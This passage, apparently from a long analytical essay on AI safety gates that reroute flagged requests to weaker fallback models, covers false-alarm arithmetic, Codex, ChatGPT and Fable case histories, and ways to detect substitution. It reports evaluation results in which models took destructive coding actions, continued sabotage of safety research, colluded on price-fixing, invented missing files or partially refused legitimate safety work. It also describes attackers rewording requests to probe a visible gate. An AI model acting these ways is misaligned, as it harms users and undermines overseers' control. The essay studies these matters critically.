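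Their remedy, for detectors that measure similarity to a topic, is to make the scores compete. The system divides each score by a small number called the temperature, here 0.1, applies the exponential function, and divides each result by the total:

σ̃ᵢ = exp(sᵢ / 0.1) / Σ exp(sⱼ / 0.1)

In the tunnelling example, scores of 0.52 for mathematics, 0.89 for science and 0.31 for a third category become about 0.02, 0.97 and 0.003, so only science clears the threshold of 0.5. (The paper prints 0.24, 0.72 and 0.04, apparently through an arithmetic slip, but the result is the same.) At ordinary temperatures, guaranteeing that at most one detector fires requires a threshold of at least one half. Liu and colleagues state that any threshold above 1/k is enough for k detectors, but with three detectors, normalised scores of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10 would put two of them above one third.

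Normalising the detectors' scores so that they sum to one suits a choice between a mathematics model and a science model. It would be dangerous in an intent gate, because a request can be harmful in two ways at once. Suppose somebody asks how to break into a laboratory's DNA synthesiser, and the biology and hacking detectors both score the request 0.9. After normalisation, each score is just under 0.5, because the other detectors take a small share. If the threshold is 0.5, neither detector fires and the request goes to the main model.

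An intent gate should compare expected losses rather than the classifiers' confidence. A 0.2% chance of a biological harm with a severity of 10,000 has an expected loss of 20, while a 1% chance of a cyber harm with a severity of 500 has an expected loss of 5. The biology rule should take priority even though its probability is lower, so it can be right to ignore the more confident detector. The choice of fallback needs similar care. A request that triggers both Fable's biology and hacking classifiers should presumably go to Opus 4.8, since Anthropic won't let Opus 5 handle the hacking part.

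A second alarm is also weaker evidence when the two detectors tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose two detectors of the same harm each have the error rates in the million-session example. If their errors are independent, a request that sets off both has about a 5% chance of being malicious. If both react to the same word, the second alarm adds no evidence and the chance is still 0.24%. An operator who treats two similar detectors as independent could overestimate that chance more than twentyfold.

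The number of false alarms also depends on how the detectors are combined. Requiring two stages to agree, as Fable 5.1's gate does, reduces false alarms. Adding detectors for different subjects increases them, because any one detector can trigger a reroute. Three detectors that each fire on 2% of harmless sessions would together reroute nearly 6% if their errors were independent.

### How errors accumulate

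A false-alarm rate that is tolerable for a single question can be a nuisance in a long conversation. If each turn has an independent probability f of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in n turns is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If the classifier raises false alarms on 0.2% of turns, a 25-turn session has about a 5% chance of at least one. For an AI agent that takes 200 turns to finish a programming job, the chance is 33%. To keep that chance at 5%, the operator would need a false alarm rate of about 0.026% per turn, or one in 3,900 turns.

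A rerouted conversation stays on the fallback model for about an hour, so a false alarm can also affect later turns. If a 200-turn Fable run finishes within that time, a false-alarm rate of 0.2% means the fallback model answers about 18% of the turns on average. When the false alarm comes on an early turn, its harm C is that of downgrading almost the whole job.

In practice, false alarms cluster, because one person tends to send similar requests and an innocent file that sets off a classifier may remain in the conversation. Suppose 2% of users work on subjects where the gate fires on 10% of turns, and it never fires for anyone else. The average is still 0.2% per turn. Only about 2% of all 25-turn sessions now contain a false alarm, compared with 5% if errors were independent, but 93% of the affected users' sessions do.

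### What happened in Codex

Users of Codex reported false alarms soon after its gate appeared. On February 12, 2026, a paying user noticed that Codex had become slower and felt different, and turned on its logs. The excerpt they posted in the Hacker News thread *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026) lists a December 2025 version of GPT-5.2 as the model behind a completed response. The thread also includes a report that the problem returned after the user had passed OpenAI's identity check for security work. The log is good evidence that one account got the weaker model, but it doesn't include a reason for the switch, so it doesn't prove that the cyber classifier was responsible. One account also can't show how widespread the problem was.

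Later complaints show more clearly what the classifier got wrong. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*, a personal blog post, collects reports that users of OpenAI's Codex filed on GitHub. One person was tidying up a user interface in April when the warning appeared. Another was speeding up a machine-learning model for a competition, and a third was reworking an interface for a video downloader that used their own browser cookies. In the first case, OpenAI's collaborators on the project thanked the user and said the report would help them tune the classifier.

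Complaints continued into August. *Codex CLI's Cyber-Safety Model*, from the same blog, describes warnings set off by words such as "token" and "sync", which are common in ordinary software. It also reports that a flag could persist across unrelated sessions on the same account, even after the user logged out. Some affected users couldn't complete the verification meant to help them.

These reports are a weak basis for estimating a rate, because only people who were flagged have a reason to post, and the link to particular words is inferred from their complaints. But the reports do show that errors in Codex cluster by account, so the calculation that assumes independent errors is a poor model of what users experience. The effect on a wrongly flagged programmer depends mainly on how long the flag lasts.

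### What happened with Fable

Anthropic reported at Fable 5's launch in June that its safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. A security practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief took this for a false-positive rate of roughly 5%, and said that legitimate security prompts had triggered the safeguards significantly more often in their tests. References to catalogued software flaws and to "impact analysis", both routine in defensive work, were frequent causes.

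The 5% figure counts every session with a reroute, even if the reroute was justified. This makes little difference when attacks are rare. In the million-session example, the gate reroutes 4.01% of all sessions and 4.00% of harmless ones. More importantly, Anthropic averaged over all users, while the practitioner tested only security work, so their findings can both be true.

A per-session figure also gives a quick question the same weight as a day's work by an agent. Suppose 95% of sessions last five turns and 5% last 200, with an independent false-alarm rate of 0.2% per turn. Fewer than 3% of all sessions would contain a false alarm, but about a third of the 200-turn sessions would. Anthropic's launch figure isn't broken down by session length or profession, so it can't show whether people with the most demanding work had the most false alarms.

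When Anthropic revised its safeguard on frontier AI development in June, a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that "users may experience more false positives" while the company refined its classifiers to respond to new threats.

False alarms increased most clearly with the classifier that Anthropic added for Fable 5's return on July 1. It blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also raised more false alarms in ordinary coding. Even before this addition, the safety margin was much larger than in any of Anthropic's previous launches.

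The threshold rule offers little support for the new classifier if L covers only the harm from the technique itself, because weaker models could do the same work. Anthropic could argue that the broader margin also stops similar but more serious attempts. It also had reason to be strict because a miss had just led to the suspension of its best public model for nearly three weeks. The suspension hurt Anthropic and its customers, but it came from the government's reaction rather than from an attack. An operator that includes such losses in L will choose a lower threshold than one that counts only the damage attackers could do.

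The first large reduction came in August, for biology. Anthropic wrote more detailed exemptions for harmless uses into the classifier's rules, consulted internal and external experts, and retrained the classifier on new data. It then checked that the new version still generally fired on harmful and dual-use research. Anthropic first described the result as an 85% drop in biology-related reroutes generally. In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* applied the figure only to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine, which better fits the experience of professional biologists.

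Anthropic also told users of Claude Code, its programming tool, to expect about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session with Fable 5.1. Part of the drop came from a policy change, because Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for vulnerabilities in source code and Fable 5 was not. The change helps programmers who want their code checked, but allowing requests that used to be stopped on purpose doesn't make the classifier any better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones.

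The system card has some evidence of improvement outside vulnerability finding. On defensive tasks such as patching known flaws and responding to incidents, Fable 5.1's gate blocked significantly less traffic than Fable 5's, but still more than Opus 5's.

By then the false alarms had a commercial cost. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, in part because of the interventions. This is one businessman's account, and his company may benefit when customers spread their work across several models. Still, a customer who leaves takes all their harmless work elsewhere, including requests the gate would never have rerouted. An estimate of C based only on the quality of the rerouted answers would omit this lost business.

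Anthropic says it kept a wide safety margin on Fable 5.1 because the model is better at hacking. With its safeguards off, Fable 5.1 wrote full working exploits in 245 of 250 trials on an old version of the Firefox browser, compared with 131 for Opus 5. The wide margin fits the threshold rule, since a more dangerous main model means a larger L and a lower threshold. False alarms will therefore tend to increase with each more capable model, unless the classifiers' ability to tell requests apart improves quickly enough to compensate.

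## Character across a switch

A reroute can change how the system behaves as well as how much it knows. A model's character is its set of stable dispositions, or what it tends to do across many situations. Establishing a disposition takes many trials. If one version asks before deleting files in 98 of 100 trials and another asks in 80, their characters differ in that respect.

Topic largely determines when the gate in Claude Fable 5 fires, so the system's character also varies by topic. A user gets Fable 5's dispositions while working on a spreadsheet and Claude Opus 4.8's after asking about an exploit.

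### Four kinds of continuity

Suppose somebody has spent an afternoon with Fable 5 repairing a company's backup system. A message about an old security flaw triggers the gate, and Opus 4.8 takes over. Four things could change:

- Manner is how the model talks. Fable 5 might have been brief and dry, while Opus 4.8 answers in long, friendly paragraphs.
- Values are what the model cares about and how much weight each thing gets. One version might delete an old backup to free up space, while the other would ask first.
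- Commitments are what the model agreed to earlier in the conversation. Fable 5 might have promised to leave the customer database alone until the user had copied it, and Opus 4.8 might start editing it.
- Competence is what the model can do. Opus 4.8 might be unable to finish a repair that Fable 5 had half worked out.

A reroute can break all four. Fable's gate deliberately reduces competence, and ChatGPT's deliberately changed how the system treated an upset person. Changes in values are usually a side effect. Commitments have partial protection because the fallback model can read earlier promises in the conversation, though it may give them less weight than the original model would.

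### How Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 differ

Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5, so tests of Mythos 5 without safeguards show the main model's dispositions. Anthropic's June 2026 system card compares Mythos 5 with Opus 4.8, which still answers flagged hacking requests. The comparison doesn't cover later Fable models or Opus 5, the current fallback for biology.

Anthropic tested Claude models for destructive actions in coding. It collected internal sessions in which a Claude model had done damage without permission, for example by deleting files or altering a live database. It cut each record just before the damage and let each model continue for up to eight actions in a simulated environment. Another Claude model then rated what they did. Mythos 5 took destructive actions and bypassed safety guardrails more often than Opus 4.8. Its destructive actions also tended to have wider effects, for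 example on a shared database instead of one person's code. Such behaviour was still rare, at 1–2% of sessions, even though Anthropic had chosen situations in which a model had already done damage.

Andon Labs, an outside tester, had Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 run competing vending-machine businesses in a simulation. It told them that only the most profitable would continue operating after a year. Only Fable 5 initiated price-fixing. It sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8 did, but its rate of collusion was more than twice as high even after adjusting for that. In its reasoning, Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation" before going ahead. It sometimes justified misconduct on the grounds that nobody real would suffer, so it might behave better with real customers. It refused to commit insurance fraud.

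Fable's intent classifier never switched to the better-behaved model in these simulations, because price-fixing isn't one of the subjects it screens for.

The UK AI Security Institute asked the models to work as AI research agents on safety projects. Mythos 5 partially refused in 7.2% of cases, compared with 15.5% for Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 did not sabotage the research on its own initiative. In a second test, the institute gave each model a record in which it appeared to have already begun sabotaging the work. Mythos 5 actively continued the sabotage in 14% of cases, compared with 1% for Opus 4.8.

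Anthropic's honesty tests also included prompts that referred to something missing, such as a file the user had forgotten to attach. The honest response is to say that it is missing.

| | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Partially refused legitimate safety research | 7.2% | 15.5% |
| Continued sabotage that had already begun | 14% | 1% |
| Avoided inventing results from a tool it didn't have | 87% | 95% |
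| Avoided inventing a missing file or message | 82% | 91% |

Opus 4.8 did better on every row except the first. A reroute in the middle of a coding session may therefore leave the user with a somewhat less skilled model that is less likely to delete something by accident. Mythos 5 gave more correct answers on knowledge questions, but Opus 4.8 gave fewer wrong ones on three of the four tests because it declined to guess more often.

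The two models seem closer in the traits people usually call personality. For each model, Anthropic ran about 2,900 simulated investigations, in which one AI system probed the model and another scored it on traits including warmth, humour, intellectual depth and support for the user's autonomy. Mythos 5's character was broadly similar to Opus 4.8's. A user could therefore find the new model's manner familiar and not realise that it differs in how likely it is to act without asking.

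### Taking over a conversation

The fallback model has to continue a conversation it didn't write, and it gets the text but not the first model's internal state. As *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) explains, a model stores numerical summaries of each token it reads, and its attention mechanism uses them to predict later tokens. In Llama 3 70B, the prediction at token 101 draws on 64,000 links to earlier positions. The fallback model has different weights, so it has to read the conversation from the start and build its own summaries.

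A switch may also discard the first model's written reasoning. Claude models work through a problem before answering, and the API returns this reasoning in encrypted "thinking blocks". According to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, Fable 5.1's blocks carry over only to the same model or a newer one, so the API drops them when Fable 5.1 hands a request to an older Opus model. If the switch comes partway through a streamed answer, Anthropic passes on only the text of the partial answer.

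Some of this loss is deliberate. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* lists limits on moving reasoning from advanced models to less capable ones among the company's defences against distillation. But if Fable 5.1 rules out an obvious repair in its reasoning because the repair would lock everyone out of their accounts, and doesn't mention this in its answer, the fallback model might recommend that repair.

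Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, measured how a handover affects the quality of the next answer. One model, A, wrote every turn of a conversation except the last, and another, B, wrote the last one. They compared B's score with what it got when it had written the whole conversation itself:

effect of the switch = score(A, then B) − score(B throughout)

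One study tested every pairing of nine models on 200 conversations from each of two benchmarks. One asks questions about a passage, and the other adds a new instruction at each turn, such as a required keyword or length. On the instruction benchmark, switching models changed the success rate by between −8 and +13 percentage points. The effect was statistically significant in 18 of the 72 pairings of different models, compared with about four expected by chance. The largest gain came when Claude Sonnet 4.5 started a conversation and the much weaker GPT-5-nano finished it.

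This is mildly encouraging for gates that hand over to a weaker model, because a good start can help the weaker model finish. But B also tended to stay consistent with A's earlier answers about the passage, even though B could read the passage itself, so a fallback model might repeat the main model's mistake. Switching between GPT-5 models made almost no difference on the passage questions but sometimes made a large difference on the instructions, so coming from the same family doesn't guarantee a smooth handover.

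On a longer task, the fallback model takes over more of the first model's work. In *The Handoff Tax*, Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026) switched coding agents partway through 500 software repairs. The second model always kept the files the first had edited. In one arrangement it also received the full record of the first model's work, and in another it received none. The table shows the share of repairs that succeeded when a stronger model handed over to a weaker one.

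| | Weaker model alone | Switch without the record | Switch with the record | Stronger model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 to Haiku 4.5 | 54.6% | 60.9% | 65.6% | 75.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol to Luna | 63.6% | 75.4% | 81.0% | 85.8% |

The stronger model's notes helped the weaker one a good deal. A Fable reroute falls between the two arrangements because the fallback model keeps the earlier messages but can lose the reasoning. Ganz and colleagues switched models at fixed points to study cost, but a gate switches when a request looks suspicious, so the size of the loss could be quite different.

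Switching back to the stronger model doesn't fully restore performance. When Haiku 4.5 started a repair and Opus 4.7 took over with the full record, 69.2% of repairs succeeded, compared with 79.2% for Opus 4.7 alone. Removing Haiku's record but keeping its edits raised the success rate to 72.4%. A user who switches back to Fable after a reroute might therefore get better work from it in a new conversation, although the result may not carry over because Haiku is much smaller than the Opus models that stand in for Fable.

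Both of these studies measured competence. The closest evidence on values comes from the tests of sabotage and destructive coding, where models continued from earlier turns that researchers had written or selected. The results suggest that Opus 4.8 would usually abandon misconduct that Fable 5 had begun, and that Fable 5 would be more likely to continue misconduct already in the conversation when the user switched back. This is an inference, because no gate made the handover in either test.

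### The change of tone in ChatGPT

Users of GPT-4o had already lost the model once when OpenAI began rerouting their messages. According to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026), GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, until GPT-5 replaced it in August 2025. OpenAI restored it after protests and retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026.

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 posts from the first nine days of the August protests. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and about 13% described relying on it for work or other practical tasks. Many also objected to losing the choice of model. "I want to be able to pick who I talk to", one person wrote. The posts came from only 381 accounts using a protest hashtag, and they were about a model being replaced rather than messages being rerouted. But they help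 explain why people were upset a few weeks later, when the routing overrode a choice that OpenAI had just given back.

Wu used GPT-4o mini to sort 61,846 posts made under the same hashtag from August 2025 to March 2026. Users complained about access to the model and about changes in its behaviour while it was still available. They also questioned whether the newer models were adequate replacements. Wu concludes that users don't necessarily see a technically newer version as a replacement for the old one.

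A user called Diana (2025) reported in *Behavior regression in GPT-4o narrative and psychological depth (Oct 2025)* that GPT-4o's fiction had become flatter, with answers getting shorter and losing their emotional subtext within two or three turns. Diana gave the earlier writing 14 points out of 14 and the later writing 4. This is one person's rating of a few examples, and it doesn't show that the gate was responsible. Another user in the thread suspected that GPT-5 was writing the replies, and a third thought OpenAI was saving money.

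Many users made similar complaints in a public question session that OpenAI held about GPT-5.1, a model it presented as warmer and more conversational. The Decoder reported that people had been rerouted after complaining about work, expressing emotions with no suicidal intent, or describing fictional violence in *Dungeons & Dragons*. Some compared the newer models to a therapist trying too hard to keep an emotional distance. Some neurodivergent users who had relied on ChatGPT to organise their thoughts said the changes made it harder to use. The Decoder noted that the participants were unusually engaged and that most users never choose a model.

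OpenAI's stated reason for the switch was that a reasoning model could give "more helpful and beneficial responses" to somebody in acute distress (announcement quoted in Reece, 2025). The Decoder's *OpenAI will add new safety features to ChatGPT after criticism* adds that OpenAI considered these models harder to manipulate. If that is right, the change of tone was a drawback of getting safer answers, and an avoidable one for somebody who was only complaining about work.

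Staying with one model doesn't guarantee a stable character either. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked models' internal activity during simulated conversations. The models stayed close to their usual assistant persona in conversations about coding or writing, and drifted furthest from it in those about therapy and philosophy. An emotional conversation might therefore have changed the original model's character even without a switch.

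### Was the switch or the old model the danger?

Someone who has just confided in a chatbot might feel rejected by a suddenly colder reply and stop talking. Replika, an AI companion app, provides some evidence for this worry. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, cite a Harvard Business School study in which users reported loss, betrayal and emotional harm after an update changed their companions' behaviour. Another study they cite found grief-like reactions and reduced trust. But Replika's users had lost a companion's familiar behaviour altogether, whereas ChatGPT's routing worked one message at a time. It is unclear whether many short switches are easier to bear than one lasting change.

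Critics of GPT-4o say its warmth came with poor judgement. The Decoder mentions reports that it may have assisted suicides, and a member of OpenAI's technical staff publicly called it "an insufficiently aligned model". Keeman and Keeman tested the claim that newer models had lost their empathy. They wrote 14 conversations for imaginary users, about subjects such as grief, panic attacks and suicidal thoughts, and ran each five times on GPT-4o, GPT-5-mini and the reasoning model o4-mini. Their own AI judge, EmpathyC, scored the answers out of 10.

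| Average score | GPT-4o | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.83 |
| Recognising a crisis | 8.41 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.28 |

GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini had statistically indistinguishable empathy scores. GPT-5-mini was better at recognising a crisis, and the gap was widest at the most critical moments. When a child began to disclose self-harm, GPT-4o scored 3.6 for recognising the crisis, while GPT-5-mini never scored below 7.8 in that scenario. But GPT-5-mini was more likely to give advice that should have come from a professional. In the conversation about panic attacks, it scored 7.64 for avoiding unsafe advice, compared with 9.68 for GPT-4o.

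These results don't show that users imagined the coldness. Humour, rhythm and length also affect manner, and a scale on which every model averages almost 9 for empathy may miss differences that people notice. The study also used a single model for each conversation, so it didn't test what happens when the manner changes partway through. GPT-5-mini is only a stand-in for the models that ChatGPT's gate used.

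For a person in real danger, the evidence favours the switch. Failing to recognise that a child is self-harming is much worse than sounding a little distant, and GPT-4o seems to have been weakest when a change of tone would be hardest to take. But this is a reason to use a more alert model, not to change tone suddenly. OpenAI could have trained the fallback model to keep the tone of the conversation, or started conversations about mental health with the more alert model. The case for the switch is also much weaker for the many people the classifier rerouted without good reason, since they got the change of tone but little of the protection.

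### A doctor who calls in a colleague

A switch isn't necessarily objectionable just because the assistant changes from one message to the next. In medicine, when a doctor calls in a colleague, the patient meets somebody with a different manner and different skills, which is often what the patient needs. But the patient would have grounds to complain if the colleague ignored the notes, broke a promise the first doctor had made, or cared less about the patient's consent.

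By this standard, manner and competence may change for a good reason, but values and commitments should carry over. A good colleague would also make the change of manner less abrupt for a frightened patient.

The comparison fits ChatGPT's gate fairly well when the person is in crisis, because the fallback model is there to help them. It fits Fable's gate less well, because there a specialist passes the patient to a less specialised doctor when somebody listening in thinks the question might be about poison. The danger to other people can justify this, but it isn't a referral for the patient's benefit, and the new doctor may not get all of the notes.

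Whether a second model is a second "colleague" is a philosophical question. Beckmann and Butlin favour identifying a mind, if there is one, with a particular model running in a particular conversation, so that a reroute replaces one mind with another. The philosopher David Chalmers instead treats the whole sequence of models in a conversation as one individual. The disagreement has limited bearing on commitments. A single individual should keep its promise, and if there are two, both speak for the same product, so a user who relied on the first one's promise has good reason to expect the second to honour it.

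Anthropic and OpenAI each hold their models to a written standard of behaviour. Anthropic trains its models towards the values in Claude's constitution and, when testing adherence, checks whether a model stays "grounded and stable" when somebody challenges its identity or values. In a statement reproduced by Willison, OpenAI said it aimed to follow the Model Spec in every ChatGPT answer and promised "extra care" on sensitive subjects. This allows the manner of an answer to change while the rules stay the same.

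Models that share a set of rules can still behave differently. Anthropic scored about 1,000 simulated conversations per model on 15 aspects of the constitution, including honesty, avoiding harm and respect for human oversight. Mythos 5 scored best, or statistically tied for best, on all 15, but it was more likely than Opus 4.8 to damage somebody's files.

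## Whether the user is told

A user who knows that Opus 4.8 has taken over from Fable 5 can remind it of an earlier promise or check its work more carefully. A user who doesn't know has no reason to do either. Gated systems have offered four levels of disclosure:

| Level | What the user can learn | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Notice at each reroute | A message appears with the answer | Fable 5's cyber and biology gates in the Claude apps |
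| Record in the logs | The technical data name the model, for anyone who looks | Codex for most users in February 2026 |
| Answer when asked | The product names the active model if the user asks | ChatGPT in September 2025 |
| None | Nothing marks a downgraded answer | Fable 5's first safeguard on frontier AI development, June 2026 |

These levels describe individual reroutes. They don't cover published general policies, because an operator can announce that it weakens some answers without saying which ones.

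The same gate can also inform developers of a handover without informing their customers. The API labels a handover, and Anthropic says some other interfaces emit a "session event", but if a developer's product ignores that signal, its customers are not told about the handover.

### Complaints about ChatGPT and Codex

In September 2025, people who had chosen GPT-4o in ChatGPT complained that some answers came from another model without a notice. At the end of the month, Nick Turley explained what was happening and said ChatGPT would name the active model when asked.

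Naming the model when a user asks helps only people who already suspect a switch. The answer can also mislead them if the classifier judges each message separately. "Which model are you?" is a harmless message, so GPT-4o might answer it truthfully even though another model wrote the previous reply.

Later gates labelled reroutes, though Codex's labels arrived unevenly. In February 2026, a Codex user had to turn on logging to trace a slow session to GPT-5.2, but by April users were reporting visible warnings. Fable's apps labelled cyber and biology reroutes from the first day.

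### Fable 5's hidden safeguard

Anthropic promised in its launch announcement on June 9, 2026, to tell users whenever one of the three classifiers it listed caused a handover. The fourth safeguard, on frontier AI development, appeared only on page 13 of the 319-page system card. Under the safeguard's first version, Fable 5 would keep answering flagged requests, such as ones about designing AI chips, but less effectively, and the change would "not be visible to the user". *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026), posted the day after the launch announcement, reproduces the original passage.

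Anthropic said it could create a weaker version of Fable 5 from the same weights by altering the prompt, adding a steering vector to the model's internal activations, or using parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains a small add-on like MoGU's adapters. The system was still an intent gate, with a deliberately weakened copy of the main model as its fallback.

Anthropic expected the safeguard to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The share could be much higher within those organisations. If they each sent an average amount of traffic, the safeguard would weaken the answers to at least 30% of their requests (0.03 ÷ 0.1). They probably sent more than average, which would lower that percentage.

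The backlash began within hours. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, quotes several critics, who objected to two different things. Jeremy Howard, the head of the research group Fast AI, said that Anthropic would use its best model for frontier research while hindering others who tried to do the same, which would increase the imbalance of power. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic researcher, also thought that concentrating these abilities would slow science. Their complaint would also apply to an open refusal.

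Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, objected specifically to the secrecy. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, he accepted that Anthropic was entitled to its visible cyber and biology filters, but called a model that becomes less intelligent without telling him "categorically misaligned AI". He asked why AI research requests couldn't also go through a visible classifier. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called degrading research help without telling the user "shockingly hostile", according to Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work*. Engadget also wrongly reported that the model's documentation didn't disclose the restriction. The disclosure was on page 13, where it was apparently easy to miss.

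*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* adds the practical objection that users can't report false alarms they can't see, and such reports had helped Anthropic improve earlier classifiers. It also describes friends of the author in AI safety research who were very hesitant to use Fable because they couldn't tell whether their work would trigger the safeguard. This is anecdotal, but the worry was reasonable, since research on training safer models can look a lot like research on training stronger ones.

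### The reversal

Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reported that Anthropic backed down late on Wednesday, the day after the launch. Flagged requests would now go to Opus 4.8, with a notice to the user. Anthropic revised the system card on Thursday, and its help page still describes visible handovers for Fable 5 and 5.1.

*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's explanation for hiding the safeguard from users. Attackers can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time to build. A hidden safeguard can have a narrower target, which let Anthropic release Fable quickly with very few false alarms. Anthropic called the decision "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised.

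The explanation makes sense because attackers who can see which attempts set off the gate can keep rewording a request until one gets through. The operator then has to lower the threshold to catch requests that score just below it, so the gate also reroutes more harmless ones. Anthropic estimated 0.03% for the hidden design and expected more false alarms from the visible one. Its longer statement, which thezvi quotes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, told users how to report false alarms.

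A commenter on the post about silent safeguards was soon switched from Fable to Opus 4.8 while examining possibly incorrect mathematics in a published machine-learning paper. They wrote that the work was good enough that they would not have known about the switch without the notice. This was probably a false alarm that a narrower gate would have avoided, but the notice let the user report it or try again.

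Lambert credited Anthropic for the quick reversal but wrote that it had not fully restored trust. Willison would have preferred Anthropic to drop the whole category of restrictions. The reversal did not address Howard's and Neyshabur's objections, because outsiders still couldn't use Fable 5 for the restricted work.

### Concerns about the model's welfare

Section 7.6 of the system card discusses whether the hidden safeguard was bad for the model itself. Anthropic reports that early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures, which led to "apparent distress" in deployed copies of Mythos 5. The failures resembled "answer thrashing", a pattern the company had documented in Mythos Preview. Anthropic then tracked outward signs of distress and used probes to track internal ones. It found no increase in the version it launched, compared with the model without the safeguard.

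Anthropic also considered whether the safeguard went against the model's preferences. It gave Claude models internal documents about the plan and interviewed them. Mythos 5 raised several concerns, and Anthropic says it had resolved the central ones by launch. Mythos 5 preferred the later handover to Opus but still had some concerns about it.

It is hard to know how much weight these reports deserve. Nobody has established that Mythos 5 can suffer, and the model repeatedly asked Anthropic to check its self-reports against evidence of its internal states. In a separate conversation quoted in the post about silent safeguards, Claude Fable wrote that it found silent degradation "considerably more uncomfortable than refusal", but it had found articles about the controversy online and may have been repeating the critics. The reasoning failures matter whether or not the model can suffer, because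 they show that deliberately weakening a model can disrupt its thinking in ways the developer didn't intend.

### The argument against hiding a switch

The objection to secrecy can be set out in four steps:

1. Users rely on knowing which model answers them.
2. A hidden downgrade leads them to misjudge the work.
3. Agreeing to general terms of service isn't consent to this.
4. An operator that hides a downgrade therefore misleads its users without their consent.

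A defender of secrecy can reply to the first premise that users never know exactly what is answering them. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) describes a service whose configuration kept changing under one model name, gpt-4o-2024-08-06. thezvi points out that every AI company also suppresses some kinds of output in ways users can't see. But users can tolerate ordinary changes and still expect the company not to make an answer worse on purpose. They also pay for the difference, since Fable 5 cost twice as much as the Opus models.

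One reply to the second premise is that the misjudgement is intended, because a rival lab that doesn't know it is getting weaker help is less likely to look for a way around the gate. But honest users also draw the wrong conclusions. A researcher might abandon a good idea because Fable's weakened attempt at it failed. The post about silent safeguards raises the question of why Anthropic didn't use the same method for hacking, with Fable pretending to search for flaws and reporting few or none. That would confuse an attacker, but a defender might conclude that vulnerable software was safe.

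A hidden gate also makes people suspicious of answers it never touched. Suppose it weakens 10 of every 1,000 answers about machine learning, and that half of the weakened answers are bad, as are 10% of the others. That makes 5 bad answers from the gate and 99 that it didn't affect. Somebody who gets a bad answer has about a 5% chance of having been downgraded, and no way to check. If users were told when they were downgraded, the people who got the other 99 would know that the model had simply done poorly. thezvi similarly argues that a visible gate that fires on 0.3% of requests does less damage than a hidden one that fires on 0.03% but makes people worry about 3%. The percentages are guesses, but the hesitant safety researchers are an example of the effect.

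Anthropic's terms already banned using Claude to build competing models, and the system card disclosed the safeguard, so Anthropic could argue that users consented. But people who break such a ban normally expect a refusal or a closed account, not a deliberately weakened answer at full price. The terms also don't cover false alarms, where the user has broken no rule. And the launch announcement misleads readers about the fourth safeguard by promising notices for the other three and omitting it.

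An operator could address the lack of disclosure more easily than the objection's other premises. A prominent warning before purchase, such as "we may weaken help with designing AI chips without telling you", would let people take their work elsewhere. Those who stayed would have agreed to the risk with some understanding of it. Their consent would weaken the objection, but the practical harm would remain because they still couldn't appeal a mistake or tell which results to repeat.

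Security is a good reason to keep the classifier's rules and scores secret, but a much weaker reason to hide from a paying customer that they got a worse answer, especially when an openly labelled fallback was already available.

### A notice without a reason

An operator could compromise by telling the user that a different model answered, but not why. This would deal with the second premise, because the user would know to check the work. But it would do little to stop probing, because an attacker mainly wants to know whether the gate fired, and the notice reveals that. Someone who has just asked for exploit code can guess that the category was "cyber".

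Honest users lose more when no reason is given. A biologist who is told that an unexpected handover was for "biology" can rephrase the question or apply to the right trusted access programme. Without that label, they might blame the wrong part of a long prompt or think the service was overloaded. The better compromise is to name the model and the broad category, as Fable does, and to withhold the score and the words that raised it. Those details would help an attacker much more than the category would, because they would show whether each new wording was getting closer to the threshold.

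The provider could also delay telling users which model answered, for example by adding it to their logs a day later. An attacker would then have to wait a day to learn from each round of attempts, though they could run many attempts at once. Honest users could still find and repeat the affected work. The delay would work poorly for a coding agent, which might build a day's work on the weaker answer, and for anyone who needs advice immediately.

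### Detecting a switch from outside

Several research groups have developed tests for whether an API is using the model it advertises. They are mostly concerned with companies that charge for an expensive model and secretly answer with a cheap one. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) explains that this is hard to catch because a provider can mix answers from the two models at random, or recognise test questions and answer those with the advertised model.

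One way to check a suspect API is to compare its answers with those from a trusted copy of the model. *DiFR* (2025) describes two such tests. Model Equality Testing checks whether samples of answers from the two differ by more than chance would explain. For each prompt, the rank-based uniformity test draws one answer from the API and typically 100 from a local copy, then ranks the API's answer among the others by how likely each is under the local copy. If the models are the same, every rank should be equally common over many prompts.

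Honest providers complicate matters by using different settings. *API-TAIL* (2026) tries to separate these differences from a substitution. It runs the advertised model locally and measures the surprisal of each token in an answer, which is high when the model considers the token unlikely. If S is the answer's total surprisal minus the total the model would expect, and V is the variance of that total, the answer's score is

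z = S / √V

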